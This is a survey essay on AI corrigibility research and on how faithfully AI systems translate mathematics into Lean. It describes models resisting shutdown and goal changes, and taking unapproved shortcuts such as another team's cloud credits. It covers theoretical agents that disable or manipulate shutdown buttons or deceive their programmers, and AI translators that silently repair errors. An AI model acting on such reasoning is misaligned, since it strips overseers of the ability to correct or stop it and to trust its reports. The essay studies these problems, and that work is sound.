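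In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a model could keep a cloud service running by taking credits from another team without approval. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the models' choices depend on what is useful for the task, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. But the study classified runs only by what the model did, and a model that takes the credits may simply be too persistent about finishing its task.

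Neither benchmark measures POWER, and the two measure slightly different things. Azarm and colleagues found that an agent's resistance to having its goals changed was a more pronounced problem than power-seeking, and they classified it as a separate kind of misbehavior. Yet goal preservation is a standard example of instrumental convergence, so the power-seeking rate alone leaves out some of the behavior that the original argument predicted.

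## What did attempts to formalize corrigibility reveal?

The power-seeking theorems are meant to predict when AI systems will resist shutdown. Corrigibility researchers have a more practical aim. They want to formally describe an agent that wouldn't resist, so that engineers could try to build it. Researchers have proposed several such descriptions since 2010, and critics have found a gap in each.

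### From four requirements to one button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with four informal requirements: accepting correction and shutdown, not manipulating the programmers, repairing safety measures, and staying correctable as the system changes. They then narrowed the problem to a toy model with a single shutdown button, which they didn't expect anyone to install. The agent maximizes a utility function U, which should make it shut down when someone presses the button and give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Within these constraints, it should maximize Uₙ, the programmers' imperfect first attempt to write down their goals.

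The formal list omits the informal list's item on repairs, and it covers manipulation only if the manipulation affects whether someone presses the button. An agent could therefore satisfy every formal condition while deceiving its programmers about something else.

Soares and colleagues rejected two simple solutions, penalizing deception and making the agent uncertain about its utility function. Under a penalty, an agent that gains from deceiving people would search for methods that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. Uncertainty can fail too. Suppose the programmers tell an uncertain agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and plan to express dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants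 work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Utility indifference

The method they examined most closely came from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat only gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator, so he looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

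A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by giving up 1 of its work's value. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, but interfering is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent will give up 1 to raise the chance of a press to 90%, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 is more than the 15 it would get by leaving the button alone. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, for example, staying on becomes worth more than shutting down, and the agent again has an incentive to prevent a press.

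Utility indifference therefore recalculates the reward for every action. Let Uₛ be a utility function that rewards safe shutdown. For each action *a*, the designer adds a compensating term to the agent's utility if someone presses the button:

f(*a*) = (expected Uₙ if nobody presses) − (expected Uₛ if someone presses).

The agent then expects the same total from *a* whether or not anyone presses:

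| Action | Uₙ if nobody presses | Uₛ if someone presses | f(*a*) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Spend 1 to block the button | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Build machinery that ignores the button | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

Blocking the button is now worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10, whatever the chance of a press, so the agent won't give up any utility to change that chance. It also shuts down after a press, because it has already chosen *a*, which fixes f(*a*) and leaves only Uₛ to vary.

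The last row shows the first failure. Machinery that ignores the button saves the agent a little effort, worth 0.1. If someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running, which is a disaster under Uₛ, but the compensation grows enough to cancel the loss. The agent will therefore build the machinery no matter how small the saving or how large the disaster.

The second failure is that the agent can gain by "managing the news". In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin had landed heads, so the expected Uₙ without a press is 10. The compensating term makes the total after a press 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button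 might arrange to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button.

Soares and colleagues reported both failures, with a theorem for the first. The coin problem reminded them of a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, and they thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also saw a conflict within their list. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of Uₙ until someone presses the button won't use any resources to keep its machines stoppable, and nobody had decided how much it should use. They concluded that a solution might require abandoning utility maximization, though they didn't know what would replace it.

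### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. Their robot wants to maximize a human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good for the human and a 40% chance of being bad:

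| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly informed human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The benefit comes from the human's choice, which gives the robot information about the action's value that a random power failure would not. If lightning stopped the robot half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1.

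The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot prefers it only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good will defer only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. Sometimes people don't want the robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows very little about what people want isn't much use to them.

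In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

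### Carey's objection

The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the table give the bad outcome a probability of zero. It now expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from deferring, so any chance of human error makes it act, even though the action's real expected value is still 2. If the human presses the switch, the robot will conclude that the human has made a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

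Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this objection with a series of games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. His examples use an error in the reward function, but he notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problems. In one game, a robot can take a cautious path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 in safe conditions and −50 in dangerous ones. The two conditions are equally likely, and only the human knows which holds. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky path in dangerous conditions at 54 instead of −50.

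The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. No strategy can recover that loss, because the best possible result in the other games is 2. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The robot treats a shutdown instruction as evidence that conditions are dangerous, and the sign error makes it prefer danger.

Carey then forced the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The human could now recommend the cautious path and shut down any robot that disobeyed, for an average gain of 0.9. But the robot avoided the place where the button worked whenever it could. Carey also tried a simple version of utility indifference, which worked if the detour left the robot slightly worse off overall but failed if the robot came out slightly ahead.

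This is a serious objection because people need an off switch most when they have made a mistake elsewhere. The off-switch game guarantees deference if the robot's model of its own uncertainty is accurate, but the designers may have gotten that model wrong. Carey recommended building a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and giving the robot some incentive to keep it working. He thought this was feasible but left the design to others.

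### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

In 2024 Thornley proved that, under fairly standard conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, and any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Thornley therefore gives up completeness. His agent has preferences between lives of the same length but a preferential gap between any two lives of different lengths, meaning that it prefers neither, however much better one of them becomes. This approach doesn't require the agent to care about people or to know that it might be wrong.

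Suppose an agent can spend 1 to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Value of a short life | Value of a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 20 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 4 | 19 | 90% |

An ordinary expected utility maximizer resists shutdown, because resisting is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.5 and allowing shutdown is worth only 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for a short life (5 against 4) and a long life (20 against 19). Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. It behaves as if its actions could not affect how long it runs. It can still make long-term investments, because it considers what each option would produce in a long life.

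Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. The agent steals because stealing earns more whether it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or not ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a reasonable answer for a $2 theft, but less so for irreversible harm.

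Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents this way, by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. In the latest experiments, which Thorstad describes, agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that extended the game. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between the available lengths, and usefulness by how many coins it collected compared with the most it could have collected at each length. The trained agents were nearly optimal on both measures.

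Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't count the coins a neutral agent misses by not extending the game. Such an agent extends the game only about half the time, even if a longer game would let it collect a thousand more coins. He also thinks the original theorem leaves out the most important fact, that somebody has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction, but Thornley wants a safeguard for cases where training has failed to produce an agent that cares what people want.

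The old problem with successors also returns, because an agent built to Thornley's design could create other agents that resist shutdown. He expects it usually to copy itself, since copying is easier than training something new, and the copies would also accept shutdown. He may be right, but the ease of copying doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its successors correctable.

### Other ways to change the goal

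Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's agents can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. His method keeps an ordinary reward function but changes what it measures. The agent can refuse any shutdown request or other update without penalty. For each action, its reward is the value it would expect if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no future plans to protect.

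For example, suppose a robot can go straight to its target or first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down on the way, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, going straight and accepting shutdown is worth 10.1, more than any other choice. The method also avoids the coin problem. The reward for building the arm depends on what would happen if the agent ignored the press and accepted tails, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

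Machinery that ignores the button would still look slightly better than machinery that obeys it, for the same reason as before. Hudson's extension for successors assumes a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, but producing that list is a large part of the original problem. His experiments with grid worlds and language models do suggest that the basic method can work in simple settings.

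Another option is to put obedience above everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, summarizes a proof that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore argues for utilities that allow absolute priorities, which the continuity axiom rules out. But Soares and colleagues had already warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs", since an agent with that priority might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

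In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson choose to drop one of the requirements. Their AI has the goal of being shut down but can't reach its own shutdown button. If it escapes human control, it will switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

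### Is corrigibility a coherent idea?

All these proposals assume that people know what they mean by corrigibility and lack only a definition. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An AI can avoid shutdown by disabling its shutdown button or by talking its operator out of pressing it. Most people would call the second method manipulation, but they also want AI systems to give advice, and good advice also changes what people want.

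Byrnes thinks people intuitively separate advice from manipulation by asking whose free will ultimately caused a decision. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will. This intuition treats a person's will as uncaused, although everyone's desires have earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing and conversation. An AI that understood those causes well would see that every conversation predictably changes what a person wants, and it would have no natural way to separate advice from manipulation.

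Byrnes considers several possible replacements. One is to penalize any change in a person's values from what they would have been had the AI done nothing, but even true information can change what someone wants. Another is an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing, but such an AI would be bad at explaining difficult ideas. A third identifies an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its methods, but someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips who then makes a clever plan to get them would still count as an agent. Byrnes currently guesses that corrigibility, empowerment and manipulation have no True Names in Wentworth's sense, or at least none that would help with alignment.

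This matters for proposals such as Potham and Harms (2025), in which an AI's only overriding goal is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. If Byrnes is right, defining "empower" runs into the same problem that this goal was supposed to solve.

In reply to his essay, one commenter argues that any general intelligence must divide problems among parts that don't hijack one another, so some natural form of corrigibility probably exists. Byrnes answers that human minds keep the larger goal in view while working on a smaller one, and don't contain such separate parts. Abram Demski suggests asking whether people would regard a change in their opinions as legitimate. For example, many people refuse heroin although they know they would want more after trying it. Byrnes finds this criterion a better description than "not manipulating", but not a precise definition. Another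 commenter thinks people could use their judgment to draw the line well enough in practice.

Byrnes's argument is more convincing about precise definitions than about practical usefulness. People can't say exactly where advice becomes manipulation, but they agree about many cases, and Carnap's method allows a definition to differ from a confused everyday concept. However, a powerful AI might find the cases where people disagree.

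### Useful elimination or the wrong framework?

Researchers have good reasons to see this work as useful elimination. Soares and colleagues explored utility indifference without committing to it. They listed their requirements before choosing a definition, proved that their best candidate failed, and expected the eventual framework to look nothing like theirs. Their failures also became tests for other people's ideas. The coin example exposes one kind of mistake in minutes, and the machinery example is still a problem for new proposals. An agent that doesn't care whether someone presses its shutdown button also won't care whether its machines obey the button, which would have been hard to discover from the word "corrigible" alone.

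The counterargument is that researchers may have created some of the difficulty by starting with a maximizer of a fixed utility function and then trying to make it accept correction. Whenever staying correctable would lower a maximizer's expected utility, designers have to compensate it, deceive it about its prospects or limit what it compares. Paul Christiano has suggested that corrigibility might instead be a stable disposition, because a system that mostly wanted to be correctable would help people fix its remaining flaws. Training that rewards deference might produce such a system. *The Veto Variable* notes that no result yet settles whether he is right.

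Today's language models also have no explicitly written utility function. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A much more emphatic instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. The wording of the instruction clearly matters, and the button models have no variable for it. This is weak evidence about more capable systems, which might have more stable goals.

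On balance, attempts to formalize corrigibility seem to have ruled out ideas more than they locked researchers into them. Researchers have given up completeness, continuity and long-term planning when proofs gave them reason to, and no large body of theorems or software has kept them committed to utility indifference. But they did commit early to the shutdown button. Thornley's conditions and Thorstad's version both concern shutdown, and Thorstad explicitly excludes deception and the repair of safety measures. A system could satisfy every condition about the button and still mislead its operators about other things, or gradually change what they want as a side effect of its work, until they saw no reason to press it.

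## How faithfully do AI systems translate ideas into formal language?

Corrigibility researchers mostly wrote their formal definitions themselves, so they at least knew what they had meant. AI systems can now turn prose into definitions and theorems in Lean and then search for the proofs. A proof assistant can check the proofs, but not whether the theorems mean the same thing as the prose. Almost all the evidence about translation errors comes from mathematics, where authors usually agree on what a sentence means. They agree much less about words such as "manipulate", so translations of alignment ideas could easily be worse.

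### From prose to a checked proof

An autoformalization system typically works in a loop. A language model reads a sentence and writes a candidate statement in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean's compiler checks that the statement is well formed, for instance that it doesn't multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. If the check fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. Once the statement compiles, a model searches for a proof to replace the placeholder and uses error messages to repair failed attempts. The system stops when Lean accepts a complete proof or when it runs out of attempts.

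In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful version that they built for an undergraduate linear algebra course. One model resolves ambiguous words in a student's proof and splits it into the smallest separate steps. Another writes each step as a Lean statement without proving it. A third tries to prove each step and then combine the steps into a proof of the whole problem. Finally, a model that hasn't seen the student's proof translates the Lean back into ordinary language, so the student can compare the result with what they meant.

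### Three versions of one theorem

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 including both ends. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of this theorem, which in words are:

1. If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
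2. If K is compact and f is continuous on K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
3. If K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three versions compile, but only the first is faithful. The second is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. The third is trivially true, since we can always choose x to be y, and it has nothing to do with maximums. A proof search can't succeed on the second version, which at least gives a warning, but it succeeds almost immediately on the third.

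The second version is also the most literal translation, because the English sentence doesn't mention that K is nonempty. Mathematicians know to exclude the empty set. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found at least one change of meaning in 19% of the statements that a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis.

### Errors in a shared collection

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind, Imperial College London and other institutions, describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts them into three levels, according to whether the prose was clear, left something out, or was itself wrong:

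| Level | Kind of error | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a missing hypothesis or a wrong quantifier | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Semantic, where the writer overlooks how Lean defines something | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced parenthesis | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified | Conventions that the source doesn't state | 23 | 8% |
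| Source | Changes that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical mistakes in the source | 1 | 0.3% |

In one misrepresentation, the original problem asked whether certain graphs exist, but the Lean version fixed the set of vertices in advance instead of letting the solver choose it. A typical semantic error was a definition meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none. The earlier off-button condition has the same flaw, since it can never be met.

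These figures mix human errors with those of AI systems, since people wrote the earliest entries by hand and most recent contributors have used AI tools. The 291 corrections amount to less than 4% of the collection, but that isn't its error rate. An audit of 100 statements from a fixed test set found 14 unfaithful ones, and the paper treats 14% as a lower bound. Of the 14, seven differed slightly from the intended statement but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

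Formalizing a problem sometimes improves the original statement. Erdős Problem 978 was originally to determine whether a polynomial f of degree k takes (k − 2)-power-free values f(n) for infinitely many n. A value is (k − 2)-power-free if no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. Several attempts to formalize the problem showed that it needed more conditions. The corrected version requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no such prime power divides every value of f.

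Some of these conditions exclude cases where the answer is trivially no. If k is 3, the question is about values that no prime divides. The only such values are 1 and −1, and a cubic polynomial takes each of them at most three times. If k is 5, the answer is also no when 2³ divides every value of f. Experts may have taken these exclusions for granted, but nobody had written them down.

Attempted proofs expose other mistakes. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the whole collection to search for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect its successes, they mostly find bad translations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918, which is about coloring infinite graphs, and commenters on a website for Erdős's problems found one for a closely related version. A 1969 restatement had left out the words "at most",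 which appeared in a 1968 paper.

Contributors also add easy statements with known answers. If someone can disprove one of these, a definition is probably wrong. Such tests and other basic facts about the definitions make up 36% of the collection. Both methods work best when an error makes a statement false or far too easy. If a mistranslated problem is as hard as the original, it can stay unsolved for years without raising suspicion.

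### A proved theorem with a different written proof

Once people have checked a formal statement, others can use it to test new results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is whether their solutions always stay smooth. In 2026 OpenAI proved in Lean that solutions can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement of the problem and changed only technical details such as notation. This is good evidence that OpenAI proved the intended theorem, because people had written and reviewed the statement before there was a proof to fit it to.

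OpenAI also published a written proof, and described the Lean files as formalizing that proof's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two proofs differ in places. One step solves an equation with a known function F on one side and bounds how rough the solution can be. The written proof bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5 to reach the same conclusion.

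The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves with frequencies k, which form a two-dimensional grid. In the written proof, the four extra derivatives reduce each wave's contribution to a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. Solving the equation removes one power, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof reuses a general lemma that requires a fourth power at the end, so it has to start with a fifth derivative.

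The step in the written proof looks correct, because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)ˢ over a two-dimensional grid is finite whenever s is greater than 2. The mismatch means only that Lean hasn't checked this line of the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also examine a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a different method.

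A simpler example shows how translation can hide a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so a reader could wrongly take it as confirmation of the original argument.

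This result is likely when a system keeps revising until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. The system gains nothing by following the author's reasoning, and has to abandon it if it is wrong. Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants. The Lean proof and a faithful statement of the theorem are enough for someone who wants to know whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, but anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another paper still has to check it.

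### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial equation and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. No program can decide whether n exists for every equation with nine or more unknowns, even with the help of a device that could always tell whether a program will eventually stop. The proof extends the work that settled Hilbert's question about polynomial equations, and more complicated definitions make the problem harder without limit.

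Lean makes this kind of gap easy to miss because its function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n doesn't exist. A careless translation would still set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the identity.

The theorem applies to a system that must answer correctly for every text in an infinite family, either by translating it faithfully or by saying that no faithful translation is possible. It gives no error rate for ordinary papers. It also doesn't rule out a system that sometimes replies that it can't tell, asks the author, or adds "if n exists" to the statement. Similarly, engineers verify particular programs even though no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

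Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the theorem that the current method of guessing and checking is "doomed to mistranslate". The errors they found in practice have a more ordinary cause than undecidability. Whether a bound uses four derivatives or five is decidable, and designers could make a system check for that difference.

### Silent repairs

Guo and colleagues measured how often LeanSide mistranslates steps in students' proofs. They analyzed 23 sessions in which students wrote and revised proofs with the system, and experts in the course material compared each step with its translation. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (almost 19%, though the paper gives 18%).

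In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the loop kept revising it until it compiled, which corrected the student's error. The designers had instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. In other mistranslations, the system turned a student's vague statement into a stronger claim.

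Silent repair is a serious problem for anyone who formalizes an idea to find out what is wrong with it. Bowling and colleagues learned about the reward hypothesis because they had to write down the conditions it needed. If a system adds a missing condition without telling the user, the user gets a true theorem but still believes the idea holds without that condition.

Translating the Lean back into English helps with this. The students didn't know enough Lean to write a proof, but their judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. They were checking single steps they had just written, on material from their own course, and checking someone else's definition of "agent" would be harder.

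### Can AI systems check the translations?

Since people have little time to compare every statement with its source, researchers have tried to automate the comparison. Mohammad and Sheikh's system generates simple claims that should follow from the English statement and others that shouldn't, then uses Lean to check which of them follow from the formal version. In the extreme value example, the trivial version fails this test because it doesn't imply that any maximum exists.

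On deliberately altered statements, the method caught 90% of the bad translations with 3% false alarms. A language model judge caught 63%, and flagging statements that a prover couldn't prove caught 41%. The abstract gives 41% as the result for checking whether the statement compiles, but in the detailed results that check caught only 11%.

In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples, an AI system translated "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" using monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, but Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention that no test of consequences could detect. For example, the map that sends 0 to 0 and every other natural number to 1 is a monoid homomorphism if we combine the inputs by addition and the outputs by taking the larger. Its kernel is trivial because only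 0 maps to 0, but it is not injective because 1 and 2 both map to 1. A test that included this case would have exposed the error.

AI judges can also accept translations that people reject. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had people review a system called Herald's translations of 488 competition problems. The reviewers accepted only about 66% of the translations, while an automated judge had passed about 97%. When Ospanov and colleagues paired translation with a system that proved 71% of the results, and compared the final proofs with the original problems, the two systems together had solved 35%. The separate success rates of 97% and 71% would suggest about 69%. Part of the reason for the gap was that the benchmark's own Lean statements differed from the English for more than half the problems, and were often easier.

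Those results are for older models. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight newer ones. Theory-scale autoformalization translates a connected body of definitions and theorems, where the meaning of one statement can depend on a convention from many pages earlier. For example, a linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but a benchmark's Lean version of one of its exercises covered only the complex numbers. Experts had accepted that version, and other experts later corrected it. In a larger project, every later theorem that relied on it would have had the same gap.

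Feng and colleagues tested how well models check translations rather than produce them. They gave the models 460 pairs of English and Lean statements with the relevant context, and asked them to match the corresponding phrases and mark each match as faithful or not. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell whether a statement contained any error with 93% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every error in only 34% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. It usually missed an error because it hadn't matched the relevant phrases, rather than because it had misjudged a match. These results suggest that a model can help decide which statements need attention, but its list of errors is probably incomplete.

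The models did worse when the researchers withheld the context. For 85 statements, this left the answer open because the translation was faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. GPT-6 Astra identified the ambiguity only 28% of the time. When context settled the reading, it judged both versions correctly in 97% of cases. It could assess either reading, but when the context was missing, it usually adopted one without flagging the ambiguity. This weakness is worrying for alignment, where a paper may never specify which of several meanings of "goal" or "shutdown" it uses.

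### Libraries of applied theory

Some researchers now use these tools on whole fields. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean doesn't check whether a translation is faithful to the original, and AI systems had done most of that checking. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single formalized statement without a fatal error, though this is one reader's judgment of one book.

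Alignment theory is closer to economics than to most of those textbooks, because its definitions are supposed to describe agents and institutions. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a library of research papers on economics and computation. By June 2026 it contained 11 fully formalized papers, seven of them Garg's own, and three partly formalized ones. AI agents wrote all the Lean code, including more than 142,000 lines for one paper. To make human review practical, the agents put each paper's definitions and theorems in a short separate file. A reviewer only has to compare that file with the paper, because Lean checks the proofs.

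Even so, people had reviewed only 10 of the 293 statements in these files, and all 10 came from one paper. For the rest, Garg relied on AI judges. One model translates the Lean back into mathematical prose without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. They approved 290 of the 293. Garg warns that the judges may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code. The Herald results also show that a very high approval rate from such judges can be misleading.

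The work did uncover some hidden assumptions. In one theorem about rating systems, a certain variance is supposed to strictly decrease, but this is true only if a product's quality (the probability of a good rating) is strictly between 0 and 1. If every rating is certain to be good, there is no variance to reduce. In another paper, a bound was apparently missing a factor of 2. Garg hadn't found any fatal mistakes, and these corrections are modest, but they are the kind of benefit that formalization is meant to provide.

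Checking even a short file takes expertise. One theorem in the library states that a quantity is convex, and the statement looks right, but it uses the library's own definition of convexity from another file, which someone also has to check. Garg also gives the code for Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and admits that even the project's author can't easily tell whether it is correct. A definition of "manipulation" would be harder to review, because economists agree on what "convex" means, while a reviewer would first have to decide what "manipulation" should include.

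A library can also document what it hasn't proved. *formal-mathfin*, a mathematical finance library listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, contains 804 results. It labels 19 of them "reduced cores", which prove less than the results they are named after, and records what each one leaves out. The library's list of limitations instead gives the number of reduced cores as 20, which is the number needed for its categories to add up to 804.

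Six of the 20 prove only special cases. One is named after a formula for an option on the more valuable of two assets, but covers only the limit where the exercise price is zero. Three others assume an important intermediate result. The remaining 11 assume a mathematical structure whose definition already includes the conclusion. Similarly, someone could define a corrigible agent as one that, among other things, accepts shutdown, and then prove that all corrigible agents accept shutdown. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader could tell that it established nothing only from a label or by reading the definition carefully.

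## Will AI assistants speed up understanding or premature commitment?

An AI assistant that formalizes a claim about manipulation has to choose a definition of the word, because there is no agreed one. The person who asked may not notice that the assistant made a choice.

Suppose a researcher asks for a formal version of "the system never manipulates its users". Manipulation could mean telling users something false, changing what they want, or influencing them by a method they would reject if they knew about it. These definitions disagree about whether ordinary cases count as manipulation:

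| | Telling a falsehood | Changing what the user wants | Using a method the user would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true warning persuades a smoker to quit | No | Yes | No |
| A one-sided but true sales pitch sells a subscription | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lie keeps the user's surprise party secret | Yes | No | No |

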